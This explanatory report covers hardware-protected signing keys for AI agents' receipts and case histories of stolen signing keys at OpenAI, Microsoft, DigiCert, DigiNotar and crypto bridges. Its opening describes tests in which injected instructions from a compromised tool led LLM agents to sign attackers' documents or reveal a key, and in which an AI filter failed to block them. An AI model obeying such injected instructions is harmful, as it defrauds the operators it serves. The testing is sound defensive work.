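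Qwen2.5-72B submitted the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 1 of 24. Qwen2.5-72B never revealed the key, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash revealed it in 6 of 12 trials. An operator who tested a model against one kind of attack would have learned little about its resistance to the other.

Neither 18.1% nor 0% predicts how often a working agent would sign something it shouldn't. Sambrook and Sovio told the models to follow all instructions without refusing, so that the results would reflect the checks and not the models' caution. They also left out a fourth model, which had fallen for only one attack in 48. The 0% result is largely due to the design, because a different document has a different hash and the rule rejects any document whose hash differs. The trials confirmed that the program applied the rule correctly.

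With the checks in place, the agents completed all 20 of the ordinary signing tasks they attempted. In a separate test, all 80 attempts to reuse, forge or alter a session failed.

### When nobody can approve the content in advance

An operator often cannot specify in advance which document an agent should sign. For example, it might ask the agent to go through the day's invoices and sign whatever needs signing. Sambrook and Sovio tested a similar case, in which a compromised tool fed the agent false instructions. Without the checks, one model signed the attacker's document in 26 of 30 trials and another in all 30. When the rules required a person's approval, none of the attacks succeeded.

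No person took part, however. The requests waited until the time limit ran out, which the system treats as a refusal. In the tests of legitimate work, a program approved the requests automatically. The experiment therefore shows that unapproved requests reach a person, but not that the person would make the right decision. Thieves have also tricked human signers at several cryptocurrency firms.

The AI filter cannot replace that person. An attacker can influence some of the details it evaluates, and in one probe of 60 trials it never blocked the unwanted request. Sambrook and Sovio therefore base their guarantee on approval of the content in advance or on a person's confirmation, and keep the filter only because it can spare people some interruptions. It adds about a second to each signature, and an operator could leave it out without weakening the guarantee.

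People who have to confirm too many requests may stop reading them, and the prototype doesn't limit how many it sends. If an operator's agents produce 1,000 receipts a day and one in twenty needs confirmation, the operator must make 50 decisions a day. Approving more of the content in advance reduces that number. Sambrook and Sovio suggest that an operator could commit to an amount and a recipient before the agent reads an invoice. The furniture maker could take both from its timber order, so a false invoice with a different account number would fail the comparison.

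A signing device has to check for the operator's approval before the agent pays. If the agent has already paid a fraudster, refusing to sign the receipt removes the evidence of what happened. A device that signs permissions should reject anything the operator has not approved, while a device that signs records of completed actions should sign them all and mark the unapproved ones. Using a separate key for each purpose would keep the two rules from conflicting.

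### What the experiment left out

Most of the trials used SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM and offers no physical protection. Sambrook and Sovio also connected their system to one real chip, an Infineon TPM, and it passed their functional tests, but they did not repeat the attacks on it. They excluded compromised operating systems, physical attacks on the device and timing attacks. Researchers have recovered keys from hardware in some of those ways, and NinjaLab lists Infineon's TPMs among the products that EUCLEAK affects. The experiment can therefore show only how well the checks control requests to a device that is assumed to be secure.

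The real chip was also slow, taking about a third of a second per signature. That is fast enough for 1,000 receipts spread evenly over a day, or one every 86 seconds. But when 20 agents requested signatures at the same time, the average wait was 31 seconds and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because sessions expired or ran out of quota. An operator whose agents all pay suppliers at the end of the month could be missing receipts from its busiest day.

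The checks apply only to requests that pass through them. If another program on the same computer can use the key directly, an agent that can run commands there can bypass every rule. Sambrook and Sovio therefore warn operators never to share a key between the agent and ordinary software.

The prototype recorded requests in an ordinary log, which someone with access to the computer could alter. Sambrook and Sovio recommend making the log tamper-evident before the system is put to real use. For accountability, the log is nearly as important as the signature. The signature shows that the device signed, but only the log can show which agent made the request, in which session, and whether a person approved it.

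### No copy to carry away

An intruder who copies a key can go on using it after the operator has shut them out. If the key is in hardware that prevents copying, the intruder can obtain signatures only while they can reach the device. In the earlier example, an intruder copied the key on day 10 and the operator discovered the theft on day 76, which left 66 days of signatures in doubt. Suppose instead that the key was in an HSM and that a routine password change shut the intruder out at the end of day 19. The intruder would have had ten days to obtain signatures, even if the operator noticed nothing until day 76.

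The intruder could still have signed receipts with later dates, saved them, and entered them in the public log after day 19. Log times alone would not distinguish these from the operator's honest receipts. A protected record of the hash and signing time of everything the device signed would show that it signed them during the ten-day intrusion.

If an operator's key has never left a sound hardware device, the operator cannot plausibly blame a disputed signature on a copy of the key. It has to argue that someone else sent the signing request. To test that claim, an accountant would need to know who could send requests to the device that day and who could have changed its records since. An operator that controls both the device and the only record of its use can still have the device sign a false receipt and then delete the record of the request.

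## Case reports of stolen software-publisher and login-token keys

The public cases closest to the theft of an operator's key come from companies that sign software or login tokens. Several kept the signing key in a code repository or where an automated job could reach it, rather than in an HSM. When these companies report that a "certificate" was exposed, they mean the certificate and its signing key, since the certificate alone is public.

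### Stuxnet and Nvidia

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges, made the danger of stolen signing keys widely known in 2010. In January of that year its makers signed one of its drivers with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chipmaker. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the worm in June, and the certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day researchers identified another Stuxnet driver, signed with the key of a second Taiwanese company, JMicron, and VeriSign revoked that certificate within a week. How the attackers got the two keys has never become public.

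In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates. Both had expired years earlier, but that gave little protection because Windows still loaded drivers signed with them. Within days, researchers were finding malware that carried Nvidia's signature.

### Malicious code in OpenAI's signing job

Axios is a free software library that programs use to send requests over the web, with more than 100 million downloads a week. In late March 2026, attackers took over the account of one of its lead maintainers and published two malicious versions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. The malicious versions were online for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine.

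That was long enough for an automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac apps to download and run one of the malicious versions on 31 March. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, acknowledges that the job had access to a signing certificate and to "notarization material", the credentials for a separate check that Apple makes. OpenAI used both for four products, including ChatGPT's desktop app.

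OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely not successfully exfiltrated" the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the job loaded the certificate, the order of the job's steps and unspecified "other mitigating factors". Outsiders cannot check that reasoning from the notice. OpenAI still treated the certificate as compromised, hired an outside forensics firm, and released new versions of its Mac apps signed with a new certificate. It found no malware signed in its name.

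The cause was a misconfigured job, which identified a component by a label that can later point to different code, rather than by the fingerprint of one exact version. The job also had no minimum age for new packages. The malicious versions were online for only three hours, so a one-day minimum would have kept them out.

### Why revocation waited until 8 May

OpenAI scheduled full revocation for 8 May, 38 days after the malware ran and four weeks after the notice. It waited because revocation blocks genuine apps as well as fake ones.

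Mac users can still install and run a developer's apps after the certificate that signed them expires. An Apple engineer explains in the forum thread *Developer ID Application Certificate Expires in 30 Days?* that the certificate only has to have been valid at the time of signing, which a secure timestamp establishes. If the certificate is revoked, however, users can no longer install those apps, according to Apple's *Certificates*. In another thread, *Notarization Always Fails, Now Stuck at Max Certificates, Can't Delete*, the same engineer calls revocation "a big deal" because existing products stop running, and advises it only for a compromised key.

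Each day of delay lets more users update before their old app stops working, but it also gives a thief another day to sign fakes. OpenAI could wait because Macs make a second check. By default, an app from outside Apple's store needs both the developer's signature and notarization, in which Apple scans a copy of the app for known malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* describes the two as independent, and different parties can carry them out.

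OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop notarizing new software signed with the old certificate. Genuine apps already had their notarization tickets and kept working. A thief could still have produced a validly signed fake of ChatGPT, but it would have had no ticket, so Macs would have blocked it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI also said it would revoke the certificate sooner than planned if it saw any misuse.

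This protection had a gap at the start. The signing job also had access to the notarization credentials, so a thief who got both those and the signing key could have submitted a fake app to Apple before the block began. OpenAI did not say when that was. Until then, the only obstacle would have been Apple's malware scan, which has missed malware before. ITPro's *Common malware slipped past the macOS notarization process twice* reports that in 2020 Apple notarized a well-known piece of adware and revoked the approval, but two days later the adware had a new approval under another developer's name. To check the period before the block, OpenAI reviewed everything notarized under its old certificate and found nothing unexpected. This review was possible because every notarization passes through Apple, whereas a signature made on a thief's own computer would have left no trace at either company.

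Four weeks was still too short for some users. After the revocation, Macs refused to open older copies of ChatGPT and moved them to the trash. heise online's *Alleged malware* suggests that not everyone had seen the request to update. OSXDaily's *Mac Saying ChatGPT is Malware?* reproduces the warning that the app "contains malware". The warning was false, because these were OpenAI's own apps and only the status of their certificate had changed.

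On 6 December 2022, an intruder used a stolen access token to copy several repositories belonging to GitHub, a site where developers store code. Some of the repositories held encrypted code-signing certificates. GitHub noticed the theft the next day, released a newly signed version of its desktop app on 4 January 2023, and told the public on 30 January. On 2 February it revoked the three certificates that had still been valid when they were copied. It had no evidence that the intruder had decrypted any of the certificates (GitHub, 2023).

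Users who had not updated by 30 January therefore had three days to do so. The affected Mac versions stopped working, but GitHub expected no effect on its Windows desktop app. If GitHub had timestamped its Windows programs, the soft revocation that Kotzias and colleagues documented on Windows would explain the difference.

In the Apple forum thread *Signing certificates stolen in data breach*, a developer describes losing two certificates when attackers breached an outside build service. The developer had created separate keys for the service because they distrusted it, and had not yet signed any software with those keys. All the apps in circulation were signed with other keys, kept offline, so revoking the stolen certificates would not have blocked any of them.

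### The TanStack attack

OpenAI's new certificate did not last long. On 13 May, five days after the old one's revocation date, the company published *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Malware that attackers had put into TanStack, another widely used set of free libraries, had infected two employees' devices. Codekeeper's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* dates the attack to 11 May.

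The malware searched for credentials in the code repositories that the two employees could open, some of which held signing certificates. OpenAI confirmed that "only limited credential material was successfully exfiltrated" from them. It also wrote that its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android "were impacted", which confirms that they were exposed, but it did not say whether any were stolen. The Record reported that the attack had "corrupted the signing keys", which goes further than OpenAI's account. OpenAI again found no malicious software signed in its name.

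The response followed the same pattern as in April. OpenAI replaced its certificates, arranged for new notarizations under the old ones to be stopped, and scheduled the Mac certificate to be revoked on 12 June. Only Mac users had to do anything. Under Apple's rules, revoking a developer's certificate does not affect existing App Store apps on iPhones.

The version numbers in the two notices suggest that the Mac certificate exposed in May was the one OpenAI had introduced after the Axios incident. The April notice lists ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.051 as the first release with the new certificate, and the May notice lists 1.2026.118 as the last release with the outdated certificate. If so, OpenAI had to replace a certificate twice in about two months.

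The company had been introducing tighter controls since April, including a minimum age for new packages, but had not yet applied them to the two infected devices. Its new key was exposed because it was again kept where ordinary malware could reach it.

### A seven-year-old key at Microsoft

In the Microsoft case, intruders certainly had and used the key. When someone logs in to an online mail service, the login system gives their browser a token, a signed statement of who they are. The mail server lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. A thief with the signing key can write tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords.

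In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to China, began using a stolen login-token key to read other people's email. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US government and private-sector experts. The intruders entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

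Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. It rarely changed the keys for its consumer accounts, and did so by hand. It stopped changing them in 2021 after a manual change contributed to a major outage. It had no system to alert staff to old keys still in use. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too.

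A Microsoft customer, the State Department, noticed the intrusion first, when its analysts saw unusual access to the department's mail on 15 June. The next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts, and they contacted Microsoft. The rule used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought.

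Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. The Board dates the discovery that the intruders were signing their own tokens to 26 June, but its timeline shows that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, and the Board does not explain why the invalidation came first. Once Microsoft's own systems stopped using the key, any new token signed with it had to be a forgery, which helped investigators work out what the intruders had done.

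How the attackers got the key is still unknown. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft also suspected a link to a break-in between April and August 2021, when the same group had used an engineer's account, but had no direct evidence for this. It lacked the logs to establish how or when the key was stolen.

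The Board considered the loss of a key by unknown means far more serious than an ordinary loss, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed the key. Microsoft also replaced its other signing keys and issued the new ones from systems it considered safer.

| Case | First noticed by | Days to public notice | Days to revocation | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
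| GitHub, 2022 | GitHub, after one day | 55 | 58 | Whether the intruder decrypted the certificates |
| OpenAI, Axios | Not stated | 10 | 38 | Whether the malware copied the certificate |
| OpenAI, TanStack | OpenAI | 2 | 32 (scheduled) | Whether the stolen credentials included signing keys |
| Microsoft, Storm-0558 | State Department, after 31 days | 57 | 40 | How and when the intruders got the key |

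The table counts days from the exposure, except for Microsoft, where it counts from the first known misuse on 15 May. That date is uncertain because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier. Because companies choose which incidents to publish, estimating how often such thefts happen requires large measurements.

### Rotation and a second check

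The Board found that the 2016 key would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys, automated the rotation or set up alerts for old keys. It recommends frequent automated rotation, for example monthly. OpenAI's experience in May shows why operators also need to change where they keep the key. The Board recommends that providers keep signing keys in isolated storage, such as HSMs, log all access to them, and retain the logs for at least two years after a key expires. With such logs, Microsoft might have been able to determine when the key was stolen.

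The State Department caught the intruders using its mailbox activity logs. The Board recommends a more direct check, which it calls stateful tokens. The login service records every token it issues, and the mail server rejects any token missing from the record, even if its signature is valid. After an earlier attack, Google adopted this approach as far as it could. The approach does not work for outside services that rely on a provider's logins.

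An outside log could serve as a similar second check on an operator's receipts, as long as a thief cannot add entries to it. OpenAI's signing job had access to both the signing certificate and the notarization credentials, so a thief who compromised the job could have obtained both. Notarization was still useful because Apple could refuse new submissions. A log keeper that can stop accepting receipts from a suspect key would protect an operator in a similar way, even if the thief had also stolen the operator's password for the log.

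### Old receipts cannot be replaced

Within days, Microsoft could invalidate every token made with the stolen key, and honest users probably had to do no more than log in again. OpenAI needed weeks because it had to get a new app onto each user's Mac. But the new version of ChatGPT did the same job as the old one, so once users had it, nobody needed the old signature.

A receipt cannot be replaced in this way. The furniture maker's receipt of 3 March is useful because the company signed it that day, before anyone disputed the invoice. If the company signs the same text again in June with a new key, it makes a new statement. As Itkis and Reyzin warned, it could by then leave out any receipts that had become inconvenient. The timber merchant would be right to give the new signature less weight, unless the log or the merchant's own copy confirmed that the text was the same.

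For receipts, an operator should therefore decide separately when to stop new signatures and when to reject old ones, although revocation on a Mac combines the two. Stopping new signatures is urgent and takes little more than the time needed to register a new key. Rejecting old ones can wait until investigators have some idea of when the theft happened. OpenAI's arrangement with Apple separated the two steps for a few weeks by blocking new apps while old ones kept working. A revocation rule based on log time, like Sello's, could separate them permanently.

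The second decision may have no good answer. Suppose an operator producing 1,000 receipts a day lost a key the way Microsoft did. Revoking it from the first known misuse would reject about 40,000 receipts. Revoking it from the suspected break-in of April 2021 would reject roughly 800,000, although nobody has shown that the break-in was connected to the loss of the key. The Axios case would be much easier, because the malware could not have copied the certificate before 31 March, so every receipt with an earlier log time would be safe.

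In October 2026, the hardware-wallet company Keystone had to set a cutoff date for trusting its devices. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that an intruder stole the key the devices use to prove they are genuine. The factory writes this key permanently into each device, so Keystone cannot replace it in existing devices. The company decided to destroy its unsold stock and told owners that a device delivered before 20 October could be considered genuine if it passed the verification check.

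The delivery date serves the same purpose here as a log time, because a thief with the key cannot change when a parcel arrived. But Keystone's rule uses 20 October, the day the company discovered the intrusion, as the date of the theft. Keystone has not said when the intrusion began, and a counterfeit delivered between then and 20 October would pass both tests. The company has reported no counterfeits.

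OpenAI declared its certificate compromised although it thought theft unlikely, and the result was mostly an inconvenient update. If the furniture maker were equally cautious, its suppliers could lose evidence they need. An auditor that publishes a revocation should therefore state whether the theft is confirmed or only possible, and what the evidence is. A notice without those details could mislead an accountant much as the malware warning misled ChatGPT's users.

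## Case reports of breached certifiers, signing services and log keepers

OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft each had their own keys exposed. Malware can also carry a company's name when the company's own key is secure, if someone deceives or breaks into the certificate authority that vouches for the company. For agents, the equivalent would be a failure at an auditor.

### Codes for certificates that nobody had collected

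In April 2026 an intruder obtained code-signing certificates in customers' names from DigiCert, a certificate authority that serves websites and software publishers. They were "extended validation" certificates, which require stricter identity checks. Real customers had placed the orders and DigiCert had approved them, but the customers had not yet collected the certificates, so the intruder did not have to get past the checks.

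A DigiCert customer needs an initialisation code to collect a certificate. DigiCert wrote in its incident report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*, that "possession of an initialization code, combined with an approved order, is sufficient" to get the certificate. DigiCert's support analysts could open a customer's account and see what the customer saw, including the codes. The intruder posed as a customer in a support chat, infected two analysts' computers, and used the analysts' access to read the codes.

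heise's *After malware attack* lists the computer makers Lenovo, Shuttle and Palit among the affected customers, along with DigiFors, a German security company. A customer in this position had no key to lose, because the intruder collected the certificate before the customer did. The intruder then used the certificates to sign malware called Zhong Stealer. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the security firm Expel had attributed the breach to part of a Chinese cybercrime group.

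DigiCert found no evidence that the intruder had misused any other internal system, so its own signing keys were presumably safe. The certificates were mis-issued without any key theft, and the furniture maker would have been just as exposed if it had ordered its agent's certificate from a CA with the same weakness.

NewMaxx (2026), summarising DigiCert's report in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)*, notes that the analysts' logins were tied to their own devices. This did not stop the intruder, who was working from those devices. DigiCert has since stopped support staff from seeing the codes used to obtain certificates. A certifier of agents could go further by requiring each applicant to submit its public key with the order and certifying only that key. A thief with the code could then obtain the certificate but could not use it without the customer's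 signing key.

### Outsiders found 11 of the 27

DigiCert's security team found the first infected computer on 3 April, a day after the attack, and concluded that it had contained the incident. It had not checked whether every computer the attacker might have reached was running security software. The second analyst's computer had none, and its infection went unnoticed for almost two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*.

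From 5 April, outsiders reported malware signed with certificates DigiCert had issued. Staff handled these as ordinary abuse reports until 14 April, when the pattern led them to reopen the investigation. The delay is understandable, since CAs regularly hear about customers who sign malware on purpose. But for nine days, staff treated signs of a breach at DigiCert as evidence against its customers. An auditor of agents could easily make the same mistake. If the timber merchant complained about a false receipt in the furniture maker's name, the auditor would probably suspect the furniture maker before itself.

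DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it could tie to the intruder. Outside reports had identified 11 of those, and DigiCert's investigation found the other 16. The company said it was "lucky" that a researcher had come forward and helped it discover the second computer.

Auditors of agents are less likely to be this lucky, because many security companies collect malware and check who signed it, but nobody does the same for receipts. An auditor could partly make up for this by publishing every certificate it issues, so that the furniture maker could search for certificates in its own name.

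DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it and backdated the revocation to the day of issue. Kotzias and colleagues recommended this approach, hard revocation, for mis-issued certificates, and for the intruder's 27 certificates it invalidated no genuine signatures. It may have invalidated some among the other 33, which DigiCert revoked because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. If a customer had collected one of these and signed software with it, backdating would have invalidated those signatures too. A break-in at an operator's certifier could likewise invalidate every receipt the operator had signed under its certificate.

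### Certificates that lasted 72 hours

One common proposal for limiting such damage is to make certificates expire quickly. Microsoft's Artifact Signing service issues certificates valid for only 72 hours to software publishers that have proved their identity to Microsoft. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described how a group it calls Fox Tempest had used the service to sign other criminals' malware, charging each customer thousands of dollars. The group had obtained more than 1,000 certificates.

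Fox Tempest got malware signed without breaking into the signing service. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group set up hundreds of fraudulent accounts, impersonated legitimate organisations, and very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada to pass the identity checks. Its customers included ransomware gangs, and the signed malware infected thousands of computers.

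The 72-hour limit did little to stop the group because it could keep getting new certificates. Microsoft's records show the group's website in use from 29 May 2025 to 5 May 2026, or 341 days. A thousand certificates lasting three days each would have given the group an average of

1,000 × 3 / 341 ≈ 9

valid certificates at any time. Expiry forces a thief who has copied a single key to come back for another, but it is only a minor inconvenience to an impostor whom the certifier accepts as a customer.

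Expiry also does not cancel existing signatures. Windows and macOS still accept a signature after its certificate expires if a timestamp shows that the certificate was valid at signing. One of Fox Tempest's certificates was valid from 19 to 22 February 2026. Malware signed and timestamped on 20 February could therefore still pass in June, unless Microsoft revoked the certificate with effect from 20 February or earlier. Microsoft's list of technical traces includes two signing certificates that it first saw on 18 and 21 March and was still seeing on 11 May, more than seven weeks later. Microsoft had to revoke the group's certificates even though nearly all must already have expired.

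Agents' receipts need the same rule, with the log time in place of the timestamp. An accountant in September must be able to accept a receipt from March even if its certificate has since expired. A certifier of agents must therefore keep publishing revocations for expired certificates for as long as people may rely on the receipts.

Short certificate lifetimes limit how many receipts a hard revocation can affect. If an operator signs 1,000 receipts a day and its certifier has to cancel a certificate from the day of issue, a three-day certificate puts at most 3,000 receipts at risk, compared with 365,000 for a one-year certificate. The certifier can therefore revoke much sooner, because an honest operator would lose at most three days of records to a mistake instead of a year's.

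More modest cuts in lifetime probably do little to stop impostors. In early 2026 the maximum lifetime of new code-signing certificates fell from 39 months to 459 days, according to DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025). But participants at a meeting of the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certifiers and software makers agree on certificate rules, had heard that three-year certificates almost never appear in abuse cases. Most abuse involves one-year certificates, which the new limit still allows.

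The same discussion described how impostors pass identity checks. Some set up a shell company and wait until it is old enough to avoid extra scrutiny, often three years, before requesting many certificates. Others take over a dormant company in a country that does little to check changes to its company register. A certifier of agents that relies on company registers would be vulnerable to both methods. It could limit the harm by looking for links between customers. Certifiers at the meeting said a report about one certificate often leads them to others with the same contact or account details.

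Fox Tempest adapted as Microsoft disabled its accounts, and later tried to move its customers to another company's signing service. Microsoft went to court in New York, seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Microsoft is now working with other signing services to keep the group out. Certifiers of agents would need to share warnings in a similar way, or an impostor rejected by one could apply to another.

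### A certifier that could not say what it had signed

Microsoft could revoke Fox Tempest's certificates because it knew which ones it had issued. In 2011, DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, no longer knew which certificates it had issued. It issued them for websites, Dutch government services and qualified signatures. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports on the investigation by the security company Fox-IT.

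An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. On 19 July a routine check showed that the certificates issued did not match the office records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and hired a security firm, but did not tell the browser makers. By the end of the month it believed the incident was over.

One of the false certificates it had missed was for Google's websites. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that the Chrome browser had shown him. Chrome ran an extra check on Google's certificates, and this one failed it. Somebody had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept connections to Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

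Hoogstraaten and colleagues investigated the breach of DigiNotar, a certificate authority, and identified 531 false certificates, but could not say whether there were more. The intruder had taken over all eight of the servers that issued certificates and had tampered with the log files, which DigiNotar generally kept on those same servers. A suspicious log entry could still be evidence of misuse, but the absence of one did not rule misuse out. The investigators also found serial numbers that matched no official record, including on the server for qualified and government certificates. The software could also have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

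DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder could use any active key without copying it. Activating a key required a smartcard, and DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had used the cards. The investigators inferred that some keys had been active because the servers were automatically producing signed revocation lists. An auditor of agents could sign its revocation lists with a separate key, so that the key that signs certificates can stay inactive between uses.

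DigiNotar could have limited the damage more easily if it had kept a reliable list of its certificates somewhere the intruder could not reach. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, it changed the service browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid, so that it approved only certificates on a list of known valid ones. This in effect revoked any fraudulent certificates the investigators had not found. The Cyber Safety Review Board's proposal for login tokens is similar, and both require a trustworthy list.

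*DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, permanently stopped trusting DigiNotar. DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and people were already using them in attacks. Mozilla contrasted this with an incident earlier that year at Comodo, another CA, which had contained its false certificates and reported them immediately. Mozilla blocked only those certificates and continued to trust Comodo. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's warning.

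The comparison with Comodo matters for auditors of agents because removing every breached auditor would give auditors a reason to hide breaches. An auditor that reports a breach quickly and can list exactly what it wrongly signed should be able to keep operating.

### What it costs to stop trusting a certifier

DigiNotar's honest customers had to replace their certificates too. Mozilla (2011) told websites to find another vendor. The Dutch government asked Mozilla to exempt its own certificates, which it believed the intruder had not reached. Mozilla agreed, but removed the exemption within days when an audit led the government to change its mind. The last government certificates were revoked on 28 September, more than three weeks after the government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar. The tax administration kept using its DigiNotar certificates even longer, with extra security measures.

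Removing trust in a larger certifier causes more disruption, as Microsoft accidentally showed on 30 April 2026. An update to its antivirus program wrongly identified two of DigiCert's root certificates as malware and removed them from some Windows computers. Those computers could no longer connect securely to websites with DigiCert certificates. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware* reports that some organisations took the alerts for real infections and rebuilt whole systems. heise doubted that the error was related to the April breach, but Microsoft later said that it had added the detection in response to the breach. In *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, Hanspal (2026) stressed on DigiCert's behalf that the root certificates had never been compromised.

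Even a partial revocation can meet resistance. In July 2024 DigiCert found an error in how it had checked customers' control of their domains, and planned to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. It extended the deadline to 120 hours after discussing the likely impact with browser makers and others, according to its report in Mozilla's *DigiCert* (2024). heise reported that one customer threatened legal action to avoid replacing its certificates at short notice.

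If thousands of operators came to depend on one certifier of agents, distrusting it after a breach could stop their agents from working and cast doubt on years of receipts. Everyone involved would have a reason to delay distrusting it, including the customers the false certificates were hurting. Operators could reduce that pressure by holding certificates from two unrelated certifiers, so that their agents could switch to the second one immediately. The old receipts would still be in doubt unless the operator had signed each of them under both certificates or an independent log had recorded which certificates were genuine.

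### An exposed log key

Public transparency logs already exist for website certificates. Chrome accepts a certificate only if signed timestamps from at least two logs confirm that they received it. This lets a website's owner check the logs for certificates it never requested.

On 2 May 2020, intruders used a recently published flaw in server-management software to break into DigiCert's CT2 log. The next day, Rowley (2020) announced on DigiCert's behalf, in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, that the intruders could have accessed the log's signing key. They were running other programs on the servers and did not seem to have noticed the key, but DigiCert could not prove that they hadn't taken it, so Rowley advised treating it as stolen.

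DigiCert then had to decide which log entries people could still trust. The usual rule compares log time with the date of the theft, but it fails when the stolen key belongs to the log, because the thief can write any time into a timestamp. Rowley instead used the log's last tree head from before the break-in, a short signed digest that covers every entry up to that point. Any entry it covers must have existed before the break-in, whatever the intruders did with the key later. Rowley recommended distrusting everything after 17:00:02 on 2 May, US mountain time.

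Chrome's cut-off was about a day later. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, announced that timestamps from CT2 would count towards the required total only if they were dated no later than 00:00 UTC on 4 May, when the log had stopped accepting entries. Asked about the gap, O'Brien replied that an earlier date would have broken certificates whose owners had followed the rules, without making users any safer. Every certificate also needed a timestamp from another log that Chrome still trusted, and the thief did not have that log's key.

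Removing CT2 from Chrome altogether would have made millions of certificates fail. Chrome retired the log instead, so its old timestamps still counted towards the total of two but could no longer satisfy the requirement for one from a currently trusted log. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) called the retirement "mostly a non-event" for its customers. In both this case and DigiNotar's, an auditor lost control of a key and could not be sure what the intruder had done with it. The effects were very different because DigiNotar's customers, unlike CT2's, depended on a single auditor.

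O'Brien also explained that Chrome treats almost every log failure as deliberate, because it cannot tell an accident from misconduct. The same rule is sensible for agents' logs, because the accountant then doesn't have to decide whether a log keeper was careless or dishonest.

None of the agent designs discussed earlier requires a receipt to be in two logs, though Sello mentions several logs as an option. Such a requirement would work much like a multi-signature, because a thief would need the keys of two log keepers to backdate a forged receipt. The logs would need separate systems and separate management. DigiCert's other three logs were safe because they ran on different systems, but one company managed all four, and a dishonest manager might have had access to every key. Chrome's rules at the time required one log run by Google and one run by somebody else. For agents, the operator should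 not control either log.

A website whose logs have both retired can get a new certificate with new timestamps, but an operator cannot replace a March receipt in September. When one of a receipt's two logs loses its key, the operator should therefore promptly enter the receipt in a third log, together with the surviving log's proof of the original date. If the operator waits until the second log fails too, a new entry will prove only that the receipt existed in September, by which time a thief or the operator could have written it.

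## Case reports of bridge and multi-signature key compromises

For years, cryptocurrency bridges have relied on several keys, as a two-log rule for receipts would, but thieves have still stolen hundreds of millions of dollars from them.

A bridge typically holds the coins a customer deposits on one blockchain and creates matching tokens on another, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an April 2026 briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. When the customer returns the tokens, the bridge releases the coins. The program holding the coins cannot read the other blockchain, so it relies on signers, often called validators, who watch both and sign a message approving each release. It releases the coins once it has enough valid signatures, a number known as the quorum. Anyone who can produce a quorum of signatures can therefore take the deposits, and victims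 can seldom reverse the payment.

Thieves have gotten past quorums in three ways. Some bridges needed only one key, others lost several keys through a single weakness, and in other cases legitimate signers approved something they misunderstood.

### One key was enough

On 16 January 2026, somebody gained access to a signing wallet used by the bridge of Dusk, a blockchain project. Dusk's *Bridge Incident Post-Mortem* acknowledges that this one wallet "was enough to move funds". The thief took 9,000 of Dusk's own tokens at 21:28 UTC and 2.7 million more 40 minutes later. Dusk shut the bridge down at 23:12, after an internal report.

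Shutting down the bridge did not disable the key, and twelve minutes later the thief took another 8.1 million tokens, or 74% of the total. The shutdown did stop the thief from moving them to another blockchain. Similarly, if an operator switches off its agent after a key theft, the thief can still use the key until verifiers reject it.

Dusk found no sign of an intruder on the computer that ran the bridge and did not explain how the thief had reached the wallet. It has since limited the damage a single key can do by giving the signer access to only a small balance, which staff top up by hand from a separate wallet. An operator could similarly make its agent's everyday key valid only for payments below a set amount.

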